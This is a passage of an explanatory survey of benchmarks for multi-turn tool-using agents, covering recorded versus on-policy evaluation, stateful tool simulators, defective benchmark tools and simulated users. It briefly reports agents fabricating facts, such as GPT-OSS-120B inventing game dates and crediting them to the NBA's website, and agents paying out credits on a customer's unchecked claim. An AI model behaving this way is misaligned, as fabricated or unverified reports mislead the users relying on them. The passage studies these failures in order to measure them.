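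*ToolDial* (Shim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,111 conversations written by GPT-4o, of which 1,166 are for testing. The model being tested names the next type of action, such as asking for a missing detail, suggesting a function or making a call, but never runs a tool. It also fills in a form with the function it intends to use and the values the user has given so far. Both answers must match the recorded ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and special characters. The form comes from older research on dialogue systems, where a model kept an explicit record of what the user wanted. Lu and colleagues note that in most tests of tool use, the model keeps track of this implicitly and just writes the call.

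ToolDial is about 140 times larger than the handwritten ToolTalk because it was written automatically, but some of its records contain mistakes. Human readers checked a sample of 100 conversations and gave an average score of 0.95 out of 1 for whether the assistant's replies agreed with the tool results. When a record is wrong, an agent that matches it exactly scores a point for a wrong answer.

DialogTool is closer to ToolTalk because its tools run. Gholami and colleagues describe it as having 900 test conversations with a fixed context and 30 functions from 15 apps, with the functions running in an environment called VirtualMobile. It gives separate scores for creating tools, selecting them, executing them and writing the response.

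### When the agent leaves the recording

Suppose Dana's lamp has arrived and she wants to return it. In the recorded conversation, the assistant calls `create_return(order_id="1042", refund_to="card")`, and Dana's next message is "Thanks, when will the courier come?" The tested agent instead asks whether she wants the $38 back on her card or as store credit. The question is sensible because the shop offers both, but the grader marks the step as wrong because the agent didn't make the recorded call. Dana's next message doesn't answer the agent's question, because she was replying to the assistant in the recording.

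In an on-policy run, a simulated user can say "on my card, please", and the agent then makes exactly the recorded call. The same agent can therefore pass in an on-policy run and fail when its calls are matched against recorded answers.

ToolDial includes conversations in which the user turns down a function the assistant suggested. The recorded next step is to admit failure and end the conversation, but the GPT models often instead asked what the user wanted. All four scored zero on this type of action. Shim and colleagues concede that the question was "somewhat reasonable", although it went against the prompt's instructions. The zeros are therefore evidence that the models ignored an instruction, but little evidence of whether they could have helped the user.

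Recorded dialogues can test part of an agent's ability to ask clarifying questions. ToolDial checks whether a model recognises that it should ask. ToolTalk's grader ignores replies, so an agent can word its question freely at a turn where the recording has no tool calls. Neither benchmark tests whether the question would have got the right information or whether the agent would have used the answer well, because the next user message is the same whatever the agent asks.

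Benchmarks with recorded answers can also only partly test whether an agent recovers from errors. ToolTalk returns error messages, so an agent can try again before it replies. When Farn and Shin removed the tool descriptions, both GPT models tended to use a wrong format, get an error, repeat the same format and give up. GPT-4's success on the harder conversations fell from 50% to 34%. When API-Bank and ToolDial score single steps, the agent can't retry. No recording shows whether an agent can repair damage it did in an earlier user turn.

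Compounding mistakes are hard to measure. In ToolDial, a small model trained on the benchmark's data got 77.1% of its responses to user messages entirely right, but only 28.3% of whole conversations. The test conversations have about 4.5 user messages each, so if errors were independent, the model would get about 31% of conversations entirely right (0.771 to the power of 4.5). Nearly all of the drop is therefore what we would expect from several chances to fail. It is not evidence that one mistake led to another, and it could hardly be, since the earlier messages in each conversation, including the assistant's, came from the record.

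ToolTurns lets an agent's mistakes carry over from one request to the next. The best agent resolved 69.6% of single requests and 39.8% of conversations with three requests. If errors were independent, the second figure would be about 34%, so failures clustered in certain conversations. An early mistake may have spoiled the later requests, or some conversations may have been harder throughout. All nine models also did worse on follow-up requests than on first ones, which is consistent with mistakes compounding, but the follow-ups may have been harder in themselves. A researcher could separate these causes by giving an agent the same follow-up twice, once after its own earlier steps and once after a recording of correct ones.

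Recordings have a clear advantage for comparing models because every model gets the same input at every step. A difference in score cannot come from a simulated user who was more helpful to one of them. Recordings also show at which step a model failed, so ToolDial can report that GPT-4o does well at giving final answers and badly at requesting missing details. In an on-policy run, somebody has to read the trajectory to find where it went wrong. Recordings are also cheap to reuse. API-Bank's eight dollars per conversation is a one-time cost, whereas a simulated user sends new requests to a language model in every run.

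A developer can use recorded steps to find out why a model picks the wrong function, or whether a new version has become worse at choosing functions. Deciding whether to let an agent handle Dana's returns requires on-policy runs, because nobody in the shop will replace the agent's mistakes with correct calls.

### Fixed user messages with the agent's own results

BFCL's multi-turn conversations combine features of both methods, because the user's messages follow a script but the effects of the agent's calls persist. If the agent moves a file to the wrong folder in the first turn, the file is still there in the third. The whole task fails if the agent fails a check after any turn (*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, 2026).

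The scripted user, however, cannot react to a mistake. If the file is in the wrong folder, the script still moves on to the next request, whereas a person who learned of the error would complain. The task has already failed by then, so the later turns cannot change the score.

The script can test one kind of clarification, because it fixes in advance which turns lack a needed function or argument. In EvalScope's sample run, Qwen-Plus passed five of ten basic conversations, two of ten with a missing parameter and one of ten with a missing function. It passed 19 of 20 single requests that needed no call. The samples are small, and a model passes a multi-turn conversation only if it gets every turn right, which explains part of the gap. Still, the results suggest that a model can be good at not making a call when a single request doesn't need one, but much worse at waiting in the middle of a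 job.

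## Tools that share a changing state

After an agent cancels Dana's lamp order, `find_orders` should show the order as cancelled, and a second attempt to cancel it should produce an error. Tools that read, change or depend on a shared world state are called *stateful tools*. A benchmark can test how well an agent handles them only if the software behind the tools keeps track of the changes.

### Where a tool's replies come from

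Benchmark authors have used four main kinds of backing for their tools.

| What answers the call | Example | Changes last | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A live web service | ToolBench | No | Real data and real faults | Low, since data and services change |
| A stored reply, or one from a language model | StableToolBench | No | Stored replies are real, the others invented | High for stored replies |
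| A coded simulator | ToolSandbox, BFCL multi-turn, τ-bench | Yes | Only what its programmers included | High |
| Real software | STAGE-Claw | Yes | Close to everyday use | Possible, but slow and costly |

ToolBench sends calls to live web services. Lu and colleagues class its tools as stateless, meaning that an agent's calls don't affect later replies. The replies can still differ between runs, as with BFCL's web searches, because prices and weather change and companies alter or withdraw their services.

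StableToolBench reduces this problem by storing replies and, like ToolTurns, has a language model write any that are missing. Neither kind of reply reliably reflects what the agent has done. If Dana's shop used stored replies, `find_orders` would still list the lamp as an open order after the cancellation, because the reply was stored beforehand. A language model that saw the earlier calls might list the order as cancelled, but not necessarily every time.

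In a coded simulator, each tool is a small program that reads or writes a shared database. In ToolSandbox, 44% of the tools are stateful. The benchmark saves the world state after every message, so a grader can examine it at any point in a run. BFCL's simulated services and τ-bench's shop and airline also keep their data in the simulator, where testers can reset it before each run.

A simulator leaves out whatever its programmers did not write. ToolSandbox has no timers, for example, so it cannot test whether an agent copes with an alarm that goes off during another task. A few of its tools also get their replies from live services, such as the stock search, which first checks whether the simulated phone has wifi. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such tools make results harder to reproduce, and they suggest storing the replies, as StableToolBench does.

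Most simulators also keep the same tools throughout, while real companies add and remove them. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates successive versions of an online shop and an airline booking service. A new version may add a capability, replace several steps with a shortcut or remove a tool, and the system updates the data and the remaining tools to match. It produced 200 versions of the shop and 20 of the airline. Agents that relied on memories of earlier versions often made fewer tool calls but completed less of their work, because some of those memories no longer applied.

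Testing agents in real software avoids much of this simplification. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests them in real calendar, email, notes and reminder applications. The paper criticizes an earlier benchmark, PinchBench, for testing calendar scheduling with generated calendar files. An agent can write a correct file and still fail in a real calendar, for instance because it lacks permission to edit that calendar.

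Repeating a test is harder with real applications. For each STAGE-Claw task, a checking program rebuilt the starting environment twice and compared the two copies. Liang and colleagues ran the tests one at a time because two agents working at once could have interfered with each other's calendars or inboxes. Building each task took one to two hours and cost about $35 to $40. The team built only 40 tasks and, for its main results, ran each model once on each task.

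The best model in those results, Claude Opus 4.7, scored above 60 out of 100 on 80% of the tasks. Missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to the applications appeared in 95.4% of the runs that fell short. This percentage is less informative than it looks, because the grader checks for lasting changes in the applications and almost any earlier mistake will show up as a missing or wrong change.

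### Sending a message with cellular service off

Coded simulators suit the study of state dependencies because researchers can change one setting and leave everything else alone. ToolSandbox's simulated phone has four settings for this purpose. Sending a message requires cellular service, searching the web requires wifi, and finding the phone's position requires location service. The agent can turn on these three settings only while the fourth, low-battery mode, is off.

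In the basic case, a user asks the agent to text somebody while cellular service is off. In the notation for tool calls used earlier, with s as the state at the start and u as the recipient's number and the text, the agent's first attempt gives

Exec(send_message, u; s) → (ConnectionError, s)

The agent gets an error and the state stays the same. It then calls `set_cellular_service`, which produces a state s′ with the service on, and tries again:

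Exec(send_message, u; s′) → (message ID, s″)

The state s″ contains the sent message. Both attempts use the same tool with the same arguments, so a grader that checks only the text of the call cannot tell the failed attempt from the successful one. The agent also has to look up the recipient's number, but the lookup works without cellular service, and ToolSandbox's milestones allow it before or after the agent changes the setting.

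The nested case starts with low-battery mode on as well. An agent that discovers each problem from an error message would go through these steps:

| Step | What the agent tries | Result | Low-battery mode | Cellular service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the message | Connection error | On | Off |
| 2 | Turn on cellular service | Permission error | On | Off |
| 3 | Turn off low-battery mode | Success | Off | Off |
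| 4 | Turn on cellular service | Success | Off | On |
| 5 | Send the message | Success | Off | On |

By step 3, the agent has two unfinished jobs and must return to them in reverse order. GPT-4 lost track in a similar task that required the phone's location. While dealing with low-battery mode, it requested the location again before it had turned on location service. In another run, GPT-4o spent so long on the settings that it reached the message limit before finishing the task.

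Lu and colleagues write that an agent can discover these dependencies only through trial and error. But ToolSandbox also has tools that report whether cellular service and wifi are on, so a careful agent could check before it sends anything. The simulated user has instructions to let the agent change all four settings, though a real phone owner might prefer to save the battery and send the message later.

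### Why GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5

The 2024 scores below are averages, out of 100, of how closely the runs matched the events each task required, so a score of 84 does not mean that a model completed 84% of the tasks.

| Model | State-dependency tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.5 | 63.8 |
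| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.5 | 54.9 |

Lu and colleagues traced the low scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to parallel calls. When a model requests several calls in one step, the program may run them at the same time or in any order, which is safe only if the calls are independent. In one ToolSandbox run, a search for a holiday failed because wifi was off. GPT-4 then requested two calls in the same step, one to turn on wifi and one to repeat the search, so the search could run before wifi was on.

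ToolSandbox always treats the calls in such a race as if they ran in the least favorable order, so the dependent call fails. GPT-4's search would have succeeded if the calls had run in the order written. Part of the gap therefore comes from the benchmark's rule, which is reasonable because an agent often can't know the order in which a program will run its calls. After a failed batch, the agent can read the error and try again, but every retry uses up some of its remaining messages. GPT-4 averaged 19.5 messages on these tasks, the most of any commercial model in the comparison.

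The scores only partly support Lu and colleagues' claim that larger models do worse on state dependency than small and medium-sized ones. GPT-4o, the best model overall, came close to the top in this category, and Haiku, the smallest Claude model, did worse than Opus. A model's tendency to make parallel calls explains the results better than its size does. The category also contains only 192 tasks, probably 24 situations in eight versions each, so a ten-point gap equals roughly full marks on two or three situations.

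All of these models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how current models handle dependencies. Newer benchmarks for stateful tools mostly combine dependencies with other difficulties, such as long written policies and large document collections.

### Tools named only in documents

In most benchmarks, the agent sees every tool schema at the start. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench with a simulated bank where the agent starts with only 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the bank's 698 documents on products, rules and internal procedures. When the agent finds a tool's name and arguments in a document, it can run the tool through `call_discoverable_tool`. If it never finds the document, it cannot make the change the task requires, and the bank's database ends up wrong.

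The benchmark's 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each, and the longest needs 33 calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. The card's rules and transaction history mean the agent has to cancel it instead.

Some of the bank's rules create state dependencies. For example, the bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while the customer has a pending dispute. One customer wants both to dispute a transaction and to raise a credit limit. An agent that handles the requests in the order the customer makes them may file the dispute first, which blocks the credit limit request. The tool descriptions don't list this error, because the rule is in the documents.

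Other tasks test whether the agent trusts the database over the customer. In one, the agent files a dispute, and the system marks it as under review. The customer then says that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the credits. Many agents paid them out without checking.

At launch in March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best result, completing 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7%, or three fewer successes in 388 runs. Both searched the documents with command-line tools. When Shi and colleagues instead put the necessary documents directly in the prompt, Opus rose to 39.7% and GPT-5.2 to 32.7%. Searching was therefore a large part of the difficulty, especially for Opus, but even with the right documents, the best model failed about 60% of the time.

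In a further test without access to the documents, the models averaged about 2%, mostly on two tasks that check that an agent doesn't make up information the bank doesn't have. In another test, with all 698 documents in the prompt, the best models reached about 12%, less than half of what GPT-5.2 achieved by searching. Since the prompt included the right documents, the irrelevant ones must have made them harder to use.

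Shi and colleagues also had language models explain the failed runs, then grouped the explanations. About 23% involved poor searching or unjustified assumptions, and 14.5% involved products whose terms affect one another. About 5% involved doing things in the wrong order, and about 4% involved believing a customer without checking. These shares are rough, since a language model's explanation may miss the real cause, but they suggest that state dependencies were a fairly small part of what made the bank tasks difficult.

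Scores have risen considerably since then. *τ-knowledge*, a follow-up from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports a score of 37.4% for GPT-5.5. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) dates that result to May 2026. Part of the gain may come from the setup, since GPT-5.5 could choose among keyword search, search by meaning and command-line tools, while each run in March used only one method. Even so, GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, versus 19.4 for GPT-5.2, which suggests that its searches were better targeted.

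GPT-5.5 succeeded in all four attempts on 20.6% of the tasks. The best earlier result was 13.4%, which Shi and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2 with a different search method, so GPT-5.5 improved on it by about half. Sierra compares the new result with the launch figure of 9.3% and describes it as more than double.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, adopted a new version of the benchmark on August 6, 2026, with updated tasks and a grader that no longer made certain errors on runs that recovered from a setback. Scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable. The revision may explain why Pinecone, which sells a search system for agents, cites a leaderboard score of 46.4% for GPT-5.5, nine points above Sierra's figure.

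Qwen3.8 Max has the highest score, 51.3%, in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which lists results for the same bank. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 are within a point. The best score has roughly doubled since March, although some of the increase may come from the corrected grader. The newest models may be missing from the list because the company dropped the test from its main index in September 2026.

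Its replacement, AutomationBench-AA, has 657 tasks in simulated business applications, and agents again have to discover the functions they need. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 68.5% of the available credit but completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of tasks.

EnterpriseOps-Gym, a ServiceNow benchmark, checks the final state of business databases. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 fully completed 35.8% of the tasks and GPT-6.2 Sol 22.0%, according to Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026). Noeri sells a competing system, which it reports scored 50.4%, so these figures need independent confirmation. Neither AutomationBench-AA's score nor Noeri's figures show how many failures came from state dependencies.

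### Tools that don't match their descriptions

These scores all depend on the tools working as described. An agent that reads "line must be active" in a tool's description will expect an error if the line is suspended. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang tested whether tools match their descriptions in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, an audit released in September 2026.

They treated each tool's description, mainly the part the agent sees, as a contract. For most tools, they turned it into clauses a program could check, such as a condition that must hold before the call or a change the call must make. The program then started a fresh copy of the benchmark, saved its state, made a test call and compared the resulting state with the contract. It also scanned the source code for warning signs, such as a disabled check. A person read the code to confirm each finding. For MedAgentBench, which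 tests agents on simulated medical records, they checked everything by hand.

A simulator can leave things out without breaking its contract. Bellibatlu and colleagues counted a simplification as harmless if the agent could read about it. A note in the source code did not qualify, because the agent never sees the code.

The main audit covered 34 tools that change data or are supposed to, and found seven defects. Nineteen of the tools came from τ²-bench, seven from AgentDojo, five from MM-ToolSandbox and three from MedAgentBench. AgentDojo tests whether agents resist malicious instructions, and MM-ToolSandbox tests tool use with images.

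| Benchmark | Tool | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | `refuel_data` | Adds mobile data to suspended lines |
| τ²-bench | `cancel_reservation` | Doesn't make the seats available again |
| AgentDojo | `update_scheduled_transaction` | Can't turn off a recurring payment but reports an update |
| AgentDojo | `reserve_car_rental` | Confirms the end time but doesn't store it |
| AgentDojo | `invite_user_to_slack` | Ignores the email address for the invitation |
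| MM-ToolSandbox | `venmo_social` | Ignores the requested sort order |
| MedAgentBench | Writing to a patient's record | Reports success but writes nothing |

The description of `refuel_data` lists an active line as a requirement. The code once checked for this, but somebody had disabled the check. When the audit program requested 40 gigabytes on a suspended line, the tool added the data, created an $80 bill and reported success.

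This defect may not have changed any published score. About half of the 2,285 telecom tasks in τ²-bench's full file are graded on data the tool can write, though the benchmark's original paper has a much smaller set of about 114 tasks. In 1,120 tasks the reference solution calls `refuel_data`, but never on a suspended line. No reference solution triggers the seat defect in `cancel_reservation` either. Bellibatlu and colleagues replayed ten reference solutions, five for each tool, and found that repairing the tools changed none of the grades.

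They then altered the 1,120 solutions so that the agent suspends the line, adds the data and resumes the line. τ²-bench's grader passed every run with the faulty tool and failed every run with the repaired tool, which blocks adding data to a suspended line. The grader therefore gives credit for the error when an agent makes it, but the experiment doesn't show how often agents make it.

The problem in MedAgentBench affects its scores more directly. An agent can look up entries in the simulated records, but when it tries to add one, the program only checks the format of the request. It then replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully" and leaves the record unchanged. The paper discloses this design, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. An agent that looked up the record again to check its work would find its entry missing, and might reasonably add it a second time.

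MedAgentBench's grader relies on the same success message. In all 150 tasks that involve writing, it judges the write from the transcript, although 90 of them also check some live data. Published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71% across twelve models. These rates measure whether an agent sent a request with the right content, which is a useful skill, but they don't show that an agent can keep a patient's record correct over several steps, because no step changes the record.

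The audit cannot show how common such defects are. Bellibatlu and colleagues included τ²-bench and MedAgentBench because they already knew of problems there, so seven defects in 34 tools is not a rate for benchmarks in general. Their program may also pass defective tools. When they planted faults in real tools, it caught 11 of the 44 that it could score. In most of the other cases, the contract covered the fault, but no test call triggered it.

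For AgentDojo alone, they also checked all 25 tools that change data and found that at least five did not match their descriptions. One of these, which nobody had suspected before, cancels calendar events. According to its description, a cancelled event no longer appears in the calendar. The tool marks the event as cancelled, but the two tools that list events ignore the mark, so an agent that checks the calendar afterwards will still find the event.

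## Simulated users

A simulated user can mislead an agent, as a faulty tool can, by inventing a fact or agreeing to the wrong product. If an agent asks Dana, a simulated customer, whether order 1042 is the one to cancel, a language model writes her answer, so the agent's score depends partly on how well that model plays her. Benchmark designers have to decide the simulated user's goal, what information it has, what it can see and when it stops.

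### How a language model plays a customer

In τ-bench, GPT-4 plays every customer, following a hidden instruction that sets out who the customer is and what they want. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Because the shop's rules may allow only the return or the exchange, the instruction tells her to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much each would save. It also describes her as sad, in debt and "very brief".

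Without the stated preference, GPT-4 might choose the return in one run and the exchange in another, so no single final database could count as correct. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running an agent on each task, reading the conversation and revising the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones the agent rarely or never solved. Still, when they read 40 failed runs by GPT-4o, they traced four to a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instruction.

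The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, their results or the database, so it cannot tell if the agent falsely claims to have processed a return. The agent sees the tools and the shop's policy but not the instruction given to the customer. The customer ends the conversation by writing a stop marker. The agent can take at most 30 actions per run.

The simulated customer, played by GPT-4, doesn't know the shop's policy. In one run, it approved the exchange of a single item, unaware that the shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent could no longer exchange the second item. In another, it accepted a lamp the agent recommended without checking the lamp's features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also vary in knowledge and skill, and that agents have to cope with this. That is a good defence of the first case, since few people know a shop's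 exchange rules, but it is weaker for the second, where the customer had stated what kind of lamp it wanted and failed to check.

### Keeping the user from inventing facts

Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o did not reliably simulate ToolSandbox's user when given only a goal. One goal was to have the agent postpone an upcoming reminder to 5 p.m. the next day. When the agent asked for more details, the simulated user made up that the reminder was about a doctor's appointment. An agent that searched for such a reminder would have found nothing. In other runs, the model began to act as the assistant instead of the user.

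The simulated user's prompt has two additions. The first, a *knowledge boundary*, lists what the user knows and doesn't know. For the reminder task, it includes what the reminder should say ("buy a nice rich navy bathing dress"), an instruction not to reveal this, and a statement that the user has no other information. The model playing the user can then recognise whether the agent has found the right reminder. The second addition is a short example conversation, in which the user answers the same question by saying it has no more information. The agent never sees the example.

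| User's prompt | Invented facts | Failures to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| Goal and knowledge boundary | 7.75% | 3.88% |
| Goal, knowledge boundary and example | 6.97% | 0.77% |

These figures come from human labels on 1,032 runs. The knowledge boundary accounted for most of the drop in invented facts, while the example conversation did more to keep the model to its instructions. Even with both, the simulated user invented something in about one run in 14.

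The prompt also calls the agent "User B" because GPT-4o had difficulty swapping roles with an assistant. The simulated user has one tool, `end_conversation`, which it calls once the agent has finished or has failed after five tries. Lu and colleagues noticed that the tool helped the simulated user end conversations on time, and suggested that more tools might reduce its other errors.

### Users with tools of their own

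τ²-bench gives the user many more tools. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom company whose customers have to carry out part of the repair themselves. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. The customer has 30 for a simulated phone, half of which only read its settings.

Suppose a customer's mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in airplane mode and the company has not enabled roaming on the line. The agent can enable roaming but cannot touch the phone. It has to ask the customer to check the status bar, work out from the reply that airplane mode is on, and explain how to turn it off. The world state s now has two parts:

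s = (s_agent, s_user)

where s_agent is the company's database and s_user is the condition of the phone. Each side calls tools only on its own part, although enabling roaming at the company also changes what the phone can do. The formal name for this arrangement is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which several players act on a shared world that none of them sees in full.

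The tools also make the user easier to simulate, because the model can check whether airplane mode is on instead of having to remember or guess. Barres and colleagues allowed the simulated customer to act only on the agent's requests, so that it wouldn't solve the problem alone. They found an error rate of 16% for the telecom user, compared with 40% for the shop's user from τ-bench. The rates for errors they classed as critical were 6% and 12%, respectively. These rates are not comparable with ToolSandbox's, since the two teams may have counted different things as errors.

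The telecom tasks combine small faults, such as airplane mode being on, each with a setup step, a repair and a test of whether the repair worked. A smaller test set was chosen from the full set of tasks to have a balanced mix of problems. A program confirmed that each task was solvable and stayed unsolved until every repair was complete. Some simulated users also had a *persona*, a short description of someone either comfortable with phones or with little technical knowledge.

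Barres and colleagues also ran agents alone, with both sets of tools, to measure how much harder it is to work through a customer. The agents' success rate fell by about 20 percentage points when they had to guide a customer instead. In that setting, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%.

The faults and repairs are the same in both conditions, so the drop comes from having to work through the simulated customer. The customer's mistakes may explain some of it, but only about 6 of the 20 points, even if every critical error spoiled a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The models date from early 2025, so the gap may well be smaller now.

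### Requests with missing details

In ToolTurns, Gholami and colleagues start each of the 2,620 problems with a vague request and a few withheld details, both written by GPT-4o-mini. In one problem, the user has heard about a big game coming up and asks when it is. The withheld details are the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October. The agent has 48 functions to choose from, but must find out which game the user means before it can choose well.

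Alibaba's Qwen3-32B simulates the user. When the agent asks a question, the model supplies whichever withheld details are relevant. When the agent gives a final answer, the model writes a follow-up request based on the conversation so far, as a real person would. Every dialogue has two follow-ups, so each agent receives 7,860 requests in total. Two agents with the same opening request usually receive different follow-ups, which makes their scores harder to compare.

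The same model checks each user message before it reaches the agent, looking for eleven kinds of fault, such as repeating an earlier request, inventing facts or ignoring what the assistant said. If it finds any, it rewrites the message. Gholami and colleagues tested this checker and fixer on 1,272 draft messages from a separate set of conversations. The checker flagged 543 messages, and the fixer changed 536 of them. A simple program that looks for repetition and empty messages counted 335 faults in the originals and 197 in the new versions.

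In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, human readers preferred the rewritten message 76 times. They chose it in 26 of the 34 cases where the checker had flagged the user for ignoring the conversation. Where the only flagged fault was a reused sentence pattern, they chose it in 27 of 47 cases, which is about what chance would produce. Where the checker had flagged a message as too long, they preferred the original in 14 of 19 cases, probably because the fixer had cut details they found useful.

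The checker missed at least one serious mistake. In the basketball problem, the agent, GPT-4o-mini, couldn't find the Lakers' schedule and gave up. The simulated user then said it had checked the team's website and that the first home game was on October 28 against the Sacramento Kings. Nothing in the conversation supported this, and the later requests were about this imaginary game. The simulated user's instructions prohibited it from attributing invented facts to the assistant, but didn't stop it from asserting its own.

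An agent can also mislead the user. On the same problem, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B invented three dates for home games and attributed them to the NBA's website. The simulated user cannot see tool results, so it accepted the dates and asked when one of the games would start, as a real fan might have done.

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 69.6% of requests but only 39.8% of whole dialogues. The table compares it with four of the other eight agents.

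| Agent | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | Whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% | 24.9% |

Most of the drop in agents' scores comes at the first follow-up, and Opus recovers about three points at the second, whereas scores should fall steadily if agents lost track more and more as a conversation went on. GPT-5.4-mini's scores are nearly flat, but they started too low for this to show skill in conversation. It handled 28.3% of opening requests without using any of the problem's tools, and succeeded on fewer than half of those. GPT-OSS's scores also partly reflect errors in format. In 56.1% of its dialogues, it gave an answer as ordinary text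 instead of through the required tool, so the request stayed open and the user kept talking.

A more general problem with the follow-up scores is that the language model judging each request is given only that request's part of the conversation. In one dialogue, Gemma 4 correctly reported that a user's wallet held 2.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether and 3,000 of another called USDC. When the user then asked for a breakdown, the next tool returned an empty list, and Gemma repeated the earlier figures. The judge called them fabricated because it did not have the earlier result. The failing verdict may still have been right for a different reason, since Gemma never mentioned that the two tools' results conflicted.

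Gholami and colleagues did not measure how much this limitation lowers the scores. They searched the judge's explanations for words such as "fabricated" and found them in 16.5% of failed follow-ups, compared with 7.3% of failed first requests. Missing evidence could explain the difference, but so could agents inventing more later in a conversation. The 39.8% may therefore be too low, and the drop between first requests and follow-ups does not reliably measure how much harder longer conversations are.

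### Checking whether the agent asked

In AppWorld-UL, the user can say much less. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the AppWorld tasks, they removed or changed something that only the user could supply. They wrote down the missing information as pairs of questions and answers:

K = {(q₁, a₁), …, (qₙ, aₙ)}

When the agent asks a question, the user model first checks whether it matches one in K. If it does, the model paraphrases the recorded answer. Otherwise it avoids answering, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself.

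Some tasks are ambiguous, such as a request to attach a workout note to an email when there are two such notes. Others are impossible as stated, perhaps because the email address doesn't exist. A third kind requires the user's approval under some condition. In one of these, a brother has sent money for a shopping list, but the amount doesn't match the total. An agent that asks about this learns that the brother forgot to mention a paper shredder. Of the 516 tasks, 210 combine two or three of these difficulties.

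Because the user model records which pairs it used, a program can check whether the agent asked for everything it needed. An agent that guesses the right workout note completes the task but fails this check, which seems fair because it might guess wrong next time. The check does not penalize unnecessary questions, since some may be reasonable. An agent could therefore ask the user about every detail without losing points, although the most successful agents rarely did.

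Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, 48.6% overall and 35.7% on the combined tasks. Agents needed the user's information. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of tasks with the answers in its prompt, but only 12.8% when the user refused to reveal anything. On failed tasks, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the expected questions. Some never noticed that anything was missing, others noticed but made up the answer, and others asked so vaguely that the user could not help.

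Chen and colleagues read 312 of this simulated user's replies and judged only four to be wrong. The agent's score still depended somewhat on which model played the user. As the agent, GPT-5.5 scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user, 41.8% with another copy of GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues describe the simulator as stable, but this five-point spread is not much smaller than the seven-point gap between the two best agents. Some of the spread may be ordinary variation between runs.

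The restrictions also make the simulated user less like a person, because it never speaks first or volunteers information. CAREFUL-Bench restricts the user further by making its replies follow fixed rules. Building these tests carefully is also slow, since each change to an AppWorld task took about six hours to design, program and check.

### Callers who interrupt

Speech adds problems that typed messages don't have. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 tasks from τ²-bench into simulated phone calls. A language model writes the caller's words, including "um" and "uh", and a speech program reads them in one of seven voices with different accents. The simulator then adds background chatter, traffic or a barking dog, reduces the sound to telephone quality and cuts out short pieces.

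The agent and the simulated caller exchange audio every fifth of a second, so they can talk at the same time. A language model controls when the caller interrupts or murmurs "mm-hmm". The simulation can pause between exchanges for as long as this model takes to produce a reply. The caller reads a transcript of the agent's speech instead of listening to it, so only the agent can mishear.

In one call about a puzzle, the agent asked which of two problems to handle first. The caller cut in with "Jigsaw first", and the agent stopped talking but then said nothing for five seconds. Later, the caller said "Give me a moment" to somebody else, and the agent replied as if the caller had been talking to it.

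GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% in clean calls, which had American accents and no noise or interruptions. In realistic calls, they completed 26% to 38%. Google's system lost 17% of its clean score, and the other two lost 24% to 28%.

Comparing clean calls with realistic ones is more informative than comparing text with voice, because the agent stays the same and only the caller and the line change. The gap between text and voice also arises because GPT-5 could reason for as long as it needed before replying, while a voice agent has to answer quickly. Ray and colleagues note that in clean calls, the voice agents nearly matched text models that don't reason first. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to less reasoning, not difficulty recognizing speech.

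Accents lowered scores more than any other single factor, but not for every system. With accented callers, xAI's agent scored 38% below its clean score, while Google's was almost unaffected. A company that tested only with American voices would miss this. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed calls and attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent. The rest, up to about a fifth, had other causes, including the simulated caller. The voice systems date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones may do better.

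### How simulated users compare with people

Few benchmark authors have checked their simulated users against real ones. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did so for τ-bench's retail tasks in *Lost in Simulation*. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, most of them through a research website, and had them play the customer in a chat window. GPT-4o was the agent throughout.

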